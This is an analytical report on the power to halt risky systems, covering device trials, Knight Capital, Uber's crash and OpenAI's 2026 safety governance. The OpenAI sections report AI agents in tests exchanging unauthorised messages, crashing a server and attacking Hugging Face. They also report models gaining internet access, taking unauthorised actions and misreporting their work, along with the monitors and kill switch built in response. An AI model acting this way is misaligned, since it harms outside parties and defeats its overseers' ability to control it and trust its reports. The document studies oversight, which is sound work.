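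The EchoCRT trial tested a heart implant that coordinates the beating of the heart's two sides. The implant was already known to help some people with heart failure. Biotronik and GE Healthcare, which stood to gain from a wider market, paid for the trial in patients who did not normally receive this treatment. Every patient received the implant, but doctors switched on the coordinating function in only half of them. The trial stopped on 13 March 2013 on its monitoring committee's recommendation, because it was unlikely to show a benefit. The results, published in the New England Journal of Medicine that year, showed 45 deaths among the 404 patients with the function on and 26 among the 405 with it off.

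The committee's advice ended the companies' hopes of selling the treatment to this group. But continuing a trial that is likely to fail costs money and has little chance of producing a saleable product, so the sponsor had good reason to agree. The committee would face a harder test if it wanted to stop a trial that still looked likely to succeed.

A sponsor may want a trial stopped. In FAME 2, a trial of stents for narrowed heart arteries, St. Jude Medical paid for the work and sold the pressure-sensing wire that doctors used to choose which arteries to treat. Recruitment stopped early in 2012, on the committee's recommendation, because 4.3 per cent of patients with stents had died, had a heart attack or needed an urgent procedure, against 12.7 per cent of those on drugs alone. Almost all of the difference came from urgent procedures. The halt spared some patients a worse treatment, but it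 also gave the company a favourable result before the trial could show whether stents prevented deaths. An adviser whose pay depended on pleasing the sponsor might therefore recommend stopping a trial too early as well as too late.

### The FDA's recalls and fees

The FDA can refuse to approve a high-risk device if the manufacturer's quality system breaks the rules. Once a device is on sale, the agency relies much more on the manufacturer, which usually recalls devices voluntarily. If a device would probably cause serious injury or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to warn users. It can then order a recall after giving the company a chance to be heard. The FDA rarely has to order a recall, presumably because companies know it can.

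Companies must also promptly report any repair or removal made to reduce a health risk. According to the FDA's inspection manual, Congress required these reports because it was concerned that companies were correcting or withdrawing devices without telling the agency promptly or at all.

Fees from device makers have paid for part of the FDA's work since Congress authorised them in 2002. In the 2025 financial year, the standard fee for reviewing a new high-risk device was $540,783, and the company owed it whether or not the FDA approved the device. Device makers still have an unusual source of influence, because every five years the FDA negotiates with them over the fees and its own performance goals, such as how quickly it reviews applications, and then sends the agreement to Congress.

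These negotiations can affect what the FDA learns about faults. In an agreement linked to the 2017 renewal of the fees, the agency set goals for streamlining malfunction reports. Since 2018 manufacturers have been able to report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. The change also drew on a 2007 law, and summaries may well be easier to use than thousands of near-identical reports. But it is odd for a regulator to discuss how much companies should tell it in the same negotiations that help determine its income.

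The United States has also adopted a form of Europe's private inspection. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer can hire a recognised auditing organisation to check its quality system for several countries at once. The FDA accepts the result in place of its own routine inspection. An auditor who discovers fraud or a threat to public health must tell the regulators within five working days. The FDA can still inspect for a specific reason, but it may not know it has a reason if the auditor misses a problem.

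### Updating AI devices without a new review

These rules are awkward for medical AI because developers can improve a system by retraining it every few months. The FDA normally wants to review a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates it intends to make, how it will build and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without applying again. An update outside the plan may need a new review, and the plan cannot give the device a new medical purpose.

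Suppose a system flags bleeding on brain scans, and its plan allows the company to retrain it on images from new scanners. Each new version must detect at least 95 per cent of the 200 bleeds in a test set. A version that generally detects only 93 per cent has about a one in six chance of passing by luck. If the company tries four such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is slightly better than even. This can happen without anyone cheating, because discarding failed versions looks like normal development. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the company to count them, and somebody at the company should be able to reject the version that finally passes.

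The FDA's rules do not say who should approve a design change to a medical device. ISO 13485 requires a company to review, test and approve design changes before using them, but the company chooses who approves them and could choose the manager who promised customers the update. The FDA can examine the records after hospitals have begun using the new version. For labels, however, the FDA's 2024 rule requires a designated person to examine at least a sample of those checked by automatic readers, because the FDA noted that the readers had missed errors that later led to recalls.

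### Europe's proposal to loosen the rules

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's device rules. It estimated that this would save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). The European Parliament and the Council of member states must both agree before the changes become law. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) reported that adoption was expected by that summer. The proposal would also take medical devices out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, according to Medical Device Network.

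Under the European Commission's proposals, compliance officers would face lighter requirements, and smaller companies would no longer need to have one continuously available. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the Commission also wants to end the five-year limit on certificates and lower the risk class of some devices. Ending the limit would save certifiers, who have little time to spare, a lot of repetitive work. However, a certifier can now stop sales simply by not renewing a certificate when it expires. Without an expiry date, it would have to suspend or withdraw a paying client's valid certificate, which would take more courage.

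The Commission also wants time limits for certifiers' assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* describes a separate draft regulation on certifiers' timelines, quotations and costs. Manufacturers have good reason to want this, since a delay can keep a useful treatment from patients. But clearer prices and timetables will also make it easier for manufacturers to choose a certifier on price and speed, and they have no comparable way to see which certifiers are best at finding faults.

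Europe would get change control plans too. A manufacturer and its notified body could agree on a set of future changes, which the manufacturer could then make without fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The notified body, a certifier paid by the manufacturer, would decide whether to authorise the plan, whereas a government agency decides in the United States. The manufacturer's own staff would then approve each update.

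## Knight Capital and Uber: automated systems with no adequate stop

A certifier or a trial committee usually has days or weeks to decide whether to stop something, but an automated system that is already running may leave only minutes, or about a second. In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because nobody disconnected a faulty trading program. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian 5.6 seconds after its sensors first detected her. Neither company stood to gain from letting its system keep running, so a conflict of interest can't explain why nobody stopped it in time.

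### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, filled customers' "parent" orders by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong. It is a settlement with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

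The trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in SMARS. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a parent order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check.

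At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half in which it might have fixed the fault at very little cost.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter. It therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

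When the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or give alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which source was causing the buildup.

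Knight's technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Removing the latest update is a sensible first step when something breaks, and it would have done no harm if they had disconnected SMARS first.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. The loss came from closing these positions. Knight's shares fell by three quarters in two days, and a rival, Getco, helped to rescue the company and later merged with it, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The SEC fined Knight $12 million, equal to about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate. The losses had pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy before the fine, according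 to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### The price of waiting for permission

Losing $460 million in 45 minutes works out at $10.2 million a minute.

| Time taken to stop | Loss at Knight's average rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | $170,000 |
| 5 seconds | $850,000 |
| 2 minutes | $20 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

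If a technician had spent ten minutes finding an executive to approve disconnecting SMARS, the delay would have cost about $102 million at the average rate of loss. The last minutes probably cost more than the first, because the failed fix set more servers running Power Peg. The SEC didn't say when that happened, but if it was after 35 minutes, and eight servers lost money eight times as fast as one, the first 35 minutes would have cost $140 million and the last ten $320 million.

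A needless stop also costs money, since customers' orders go unfilled and some customers may leave. Suppose a ten-minute disconnection would have cost Knight $1 million. Given a possible loss of $102 million, the technician should disconnect the system at once if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the fault is real, and investigate afterwards. Few technicians at a firm that handles a tenth of the market would dare to do that unless somebody had told them in advance that they could.

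The SEC found that Knight Capital had no procedures for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. There is no sign that anyone asked to disconnect SMARS and was refused.

An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that rate they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because it already had one that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they lost too much money, but it hadn't installed one on SMARS.

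Knight had missed a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company made changes to prevent that mistake from recurring, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. Its compliance department had led a review of its controls in 2011, but the reviewers mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked. They never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

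Later reviews had the same gap, and they weren't very independent, because a senior member of each business unit had to approve the reviewers' work on that unit. A more independent reviewer might have pressed harder, but only if they had known enough about SMARS to ask about code that nobody had used for nine years.

The settlement required Knight to hire a consultant to examine its software and risk controls. Knight paid the consultant but could not dismiss them without the SEC staff's written approval, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight until two years after the job ended. European device certifiers, whose clients can take their business elsewhere, have much less protection.

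### Who must be able to stop a trading algorithm

Knight had broken a rule written to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after American share prices fell more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault goes unnoticed for two minutes, the algorithm sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

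The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and to block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", though in limited cases another registered broker may take over some checks. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the company had "processes" to comply. This was a drafting error, but his failure to notice it suggests that the certificate received little attention. The case was the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

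"Exclusive" here means that a broker can't leave the controls to its customers. The rule doesn't specify which of the broker's departments must hold them, so the traders' managers may hold them.

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades or, by itself, stop an algorithm from sending new orders, so firms must also have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without creating disorder in the market.

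The Regulation doesn't reserve the kill function for any department, so traders may control it. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have, at all times, either direct access to it or contact with someone who has access. Only direct access gives a compliance officer the power to halt. An officer with just a contact has to persuade that person to act, who may be the trader whose algorithm is malfunctioning. At Knight's rate of loss, a two-minute conversation would have cost $20 million. Article 3 gives risk and compliance staff enough authority to "challenge" traders, which is less than the power to stop them.

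Other provisions reduce the traders' control. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must the risk management function or an independent risk control function whose staff don't report to that trader. Alerts must reach them within five seconds, and they must take remedial action where necessary. Firms must have an automatic throttle, which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. A suitable throttle would probably have stopped SMARS within seconds, whoever was in charge of it. Before a firm submits an order that its controls have blocked, the risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

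Every year, firms must test whether their systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volume of trades and messages from the previous six months. The annual tests also cover their arrangements for handling disruptions, including the policy on when to use the kill function. The risk management function reports on the results each year, and internal auditors, where a firm has them, check the report. A separate rule requires firms to test emergency communications periodically, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. This rule addresses the ten-minute search for an executive.

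These tests can show that the button works and that people can find each other. They are less good at showing whether a junior employee would press the button on a busy morning with customers' orders waiting. A firm could test that too, by staging an unannounced fault and timing the response, but the Regulation doesn't require it.

Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and they appear in the FCA Handbook's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), last updated in October 2025. Under a parallel rule in the FCA Handbook, compliance staff at exchanges and other trading venues must have access to the venue's own kill function or direct contact with someone who has it.

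### Uber's stop was a person in the driver's seat

Knight had never decided who should disconnect SMARS, or when. Uber did assign the job of stopping its test cars to the operator in the driver's seat, who could take control at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a button, but the company made that job very hard to do well.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

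The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. Police who repeated the drive could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away, nearly ten seconds at the car's original speed. A person was easier to spot in that test, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see somebody. The NTSB also noted that Herzberg was crossing illegally and had taken drugs that may have affected her judgment.

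Still, people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying close attention. Researchers call this automation complacency, and any rule that relies on human overseers, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, has to account for it. The NTSB found that Uber hadn't adequately recognised the risk. Uber banned operators from using phones and filmed them with a camera in each car, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company should have concluded from so many violations in so few checks that it couldn't rely on its operators to stop the car.

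Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people. One sat ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the change to put more cars on the road.

Suppose an operator looks away 10 per cent of the time, and a colleague busy with a laptop looks away 50 per cent of the time. If their lapses are unrelated, nobody is watching the road for 5 per cent of the journey, compared with 10 per cent when the operator is alone. The real benefit of having a second person was probably greater, because people are less likely to watch television at work when a colleague is sitting next to them.

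Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations also did the safety manager's job, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for questioning the safety of operational decisions such as removing the second operator. A separate safety manager might still have accepted that change, since the tablet did make the work simpler, but would have had more reason to look at the 18 violations first if their success didn't depend on the number of cars on the road.

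### Why the car did not brake

Uber's modified Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's interfered with each other. Uber also restricted when and how hard its software could brake.

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, changing the classification several times. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to NTSB findings quoted by Fortune (2019), although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

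The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software didn't warn the operator that the second had begun. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterwards.

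The one-second delay was a poor design, but removing it wouldn't have been enough. The software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. If the car had begun braking within that limit 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, by a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures. Under the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, which is much easier to survive. The useful time had already been lost by then, mostly while the software was classifying her.

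A reactor's operators can also shut it down on their own authority, but its protection system doesn't wait for them. Uber reversed this arrangement by delaying the automatic stop so that a person could act first, but the delay was too short for most people to react. It also expected operators to leave the software's mistakes alone unless a collision was imminent. That may have produced better test data, but it discouraged the early, unnecessary interventions that a cautious operator would often make.

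### Who was prosecuted and what Uber changed

Arizona prosecutors found in 2019 no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Nobody prosecuted the managers who had removed the second operator or the engineers who had restricted the braking.

The operator and the managers can reasonably be treated differently, because the operator broke a clear rule for most of a 39-minute drive, while the managers made design and staffing choices that no law forbade. Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of a company's tests before they began, and the NTSB listed this as a contributing factor. But although the prosecution gives future operators a reason to put their phones away, it gives future managers very little reason to pay for a second operator.

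Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and let its own software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact of a collision. The software now accounted for jaywalkers and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber was also planning a formal system for managing safety risks, which the NTSB urged it to finish.

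In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. That is encouraging, but engineers can usually prevent an accident when they already know its details. Uber also reported that the car didn't brake for false alarms any more often than before. But by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so it didn't yet know how often the car would brake unnecessarily at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

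## OpenAI: a board committee that can delay releases

Unlike Uber, which tested its cars without a safety division, OpenAI has staff who assess catastrophic risks, a group of senior employees who advise on safeguards, and a board committee that can delay a release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing nevertheless broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice paused the training of its most capable models and had held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

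The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared public mission). The company builds and sells the models and employs the people who test them. The committee that can delay releases belongs to the nonprofit's board.

### Who can stop what

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

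OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

| Who | Part of | Releases | Training and internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff and researchers | The company | Test and advise | Test and advise; can stop individual research jobs |
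| Safety Advisory Group | The company | Recommends | Recommends |
| Company leaders | The company | Approve or reject | Approve or reject |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit | Can halt | Oversees; power to halt unclear |

Inside the company, only the leaders can halt a release, and they are also responsible for delivering it. The advisory group contributes expertise but can't stop a release it disagrees with.

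In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. California can penalise OpenAI for breaching the new framework, but the strictest commitments remain in the older, voluntary one. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, the new framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and the advisory group's job of judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. The report also says the new framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases.

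### A committee without the chief executive

The committee could only make recommendations to the board when OpenAI created it in May 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024). Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who would have been advising the board on whether to restrain the company he ran.

Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the power to delay a release. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* connected the change with concerns about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

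OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee the power to delay a release "along with the full board". The phrase left it unclear whether the committee could do so if the rest of the board objected. OpenAI (2025) described the power without mentioning the full board.

The committee was also to approve a framework with defined criteria for launching models. This could matter as much as the power to delay, because members can agree on criteria before anyone has announced a release date. But the committee would rely on briefings from the company's leaders and regular contact with its safety and security staff, so it would see what the company had already seen and chosen to present. A committee monitoring a medical trial, by contrast, sees the results before the sponsor does.

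### What the attorneys general required

Until October 2025 the committee's power rested on OpenAI's own decision. That month the company completed a restructuring that needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions in return. As Not For Private Gain sets them out, the most important ones for the power to halt are these:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and the measures it can require include halting a release.
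- It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security".
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can observe the company board's meetings.
- When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
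- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

On paper, this is a real power to halt, stronger than any that NASA's safety staff had before the Columbia accident. OpenAI also can't quietly withdraw it, because it made the commitments to two public officials.

It is less clear whether the power extends to training and internal use. Under the conditions, the committee oversees both the development and the deployment of models, and the OpenAI Foundation says its role covers safety practices across all of OpenAI. But the committee's express power to halt applies to releases. Its right of approval might also cover a training run, depending on what counts as an action relating to safety and security. The contract presumably settles this, but OpenAI hasn't published it. The question became pressing in July because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models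 OpenAI had not released.

The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback. That may mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that none of the delays caused it serious problems. Nobody has published which models these were or how long they were delayed, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever stopped something the company badly wanted to do.

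### Part-time directors and a $200 billion stake

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangements in September 2026, every director except Kolter sat on both boards. That included Altman, who had left the committee but still belonged to the board it is part of. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. A director who sits on both boards can learn at the company's meeting how much a delay would cost, but then has to disregard that cost when deciding about safety.

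The attorneys general required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, who has evaluated advanced AI models for the US government, appears to meet that condition. He joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also gives the committee another member who can question a technical briefing.

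The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI has not published a budget for the committee. Under the conditions, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the directors share that view, they may not have asked for staff.

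The nonprofit can afford to pay for analysts. Ten analysts at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, and the nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, or 40,000 times as much.

The stake also creates a conflict, because the nonprofit would bear part of the halt cost. If a long delay reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion on paper. In March, it said it would spend at least half that amount over the next year on causes such as curing diseases. Committee members wouldn't lose this money personally, but they could sincerely believe that protecting it serves the mission. The rule against considering stockholders' interests is awkward to apply when one of the largest stockholders is a charity with the same mission as the company.

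Bearing some of the cost of a halt can discourage needless ones. But the nonprofit can see the value of its shares at any time, while it learns about the risks mainly from the company.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

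OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the reply.

In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, so the disagreement is largely about whether they still form a team. The reporting line, which OpenAI's reply adds, is more useful to know. Specialists who answer to a head of safety are better protected than those who answer to the manager of a product. However, Jain still works for the company, and under its framework the company's leaders make the final decisions.

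The reorganisation did not remove any power to halt, because the team could only give advice. It may have made dangers that combine several kinds of risk easier to miss, because each person studies only one kind. Jain would have to combine their findings.

Three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, wrote to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, asking the company to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI dismissed all three. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, citing CNBC, reports that the company denied the dismissals were connected to the safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle.

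Outsiders can't judge who is right about the reason. But a committee without staff needs employees to tell it what the official briefings leave out, and other employees will have noticed what happened to these three. Not For Private Gain lists no condition that protects someone who writes to the committee.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests that led to the attack. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but didn't understand the significance. The same happened with unauthorised traffic, which an audit explained only in July.

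On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Soon afterwards, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

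The advice of 27 June is the closest thing on record to a decision not to halt. Stopping an evaluation for a few days would have cost far less than stopping a release, so the mistake can be explained without commercial pressure. The staff may simply have misjudged what they saw, as Knight's technicians did when they removed the working code. OpenAI's automatic monitors, which read the reasoning models write down as they work, were not running on these evaluations.

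The server crash on 4 July was a better opportunity, since something had already gone wrong. If OpenAI had required approval from someone outside the team running the evaluations, much as Millstone needed the NRC's approval to restart, that person could have asked why the agents were able to crash the server.

It isn't public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these events before the attack. A committee that reviews models shortly before release would have had no meeting where the subject would naturally come up. After the attack, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

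### Four halts in 2026

Apart from the delays that Kolter described, OpenAI is known to have halted its own work at least four times in 2026. In the earliest case, a model that employees were using for long, open-ended tasks in a limited internal rollout took actions that users had not authorised. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI withdrew access, added tests based on the incident, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored the model on a restricted basis. In the meantime, employees could not use a system that the company credited with disproving a mathematical conjecture.

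The August halt followed the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that it had shifted resources towards safety.

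OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the changes. It had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version contains no specific safeguards for such a model. By September it had placed Astra at that level, and the framework still dated from April 2025. OpenAI introduced new protections, including tighter isolation and more monitoring, but it restarted the run before publishing a standard for judging whether they were enough, much as the FAA returned Boeing's inspections without publishing the criteria.

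On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet. This time an automatic monitor caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* gives a broader trigger, which is that the company had just disclosed several cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites.

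OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anyone who wanted to resume could meet that condition by convincing themselves that the safeguards were in place. Cutting the models off from the internet was a better basis for restarting, because other people can check whether it has happened.

In the fourth halt, OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain's explanation that a model trained to stay strictly within its instructions may give up too easily.

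This closely resembles the invented example of the misleading model and the Monday release, and here the company chose to wait. It also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and a scandal would have been expensive two months after Hugging Face. The model's number also suggests that it was a revision of Astra, so delaying it probably cost less than delaying an entirely new product.

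OpenAI has published no figure for the cost of any of these halts. It later said it had made the September pause despite losing ground to competitors, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

The published accounts attribute all four decisions to OpenAI as a whole and don't name the person or committee that ordered any halt or approved any restart. Jain explained the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but may not have made it. If the Safety and Security Committee ordered any of the halts, the structure has worked in a serious case. If the company's leaders ordered them all, they deserve credit for stopping after a public embarrassment, but their willingness to stop gives little protection if they later change their minds or are replaced.

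### A stop that takes 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research work, which the company introduced on 9 November. Every research job that uses a model receives an identification number. Each time the job requests output, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. A researcher or an automatic monitor can withdraw the permission, which stops the model's output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions to avoid checking every request afresh, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

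The design deals with several of the problems at Knight and Uber. It doesn't rely on the faulty program to shut itself down, and nobody has to find an executive before stopping it. If Control Room itself fails, models produce no output until it recovers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, notes that Control Room covers research, while OpenAI has other ways to withdraw models that customers use.

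CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In the summer, that decision was the slow part. The attack happened about two weeks after the advice not to stop the evaluation, and Control Room would have made no difference if the staff had given the same advice.

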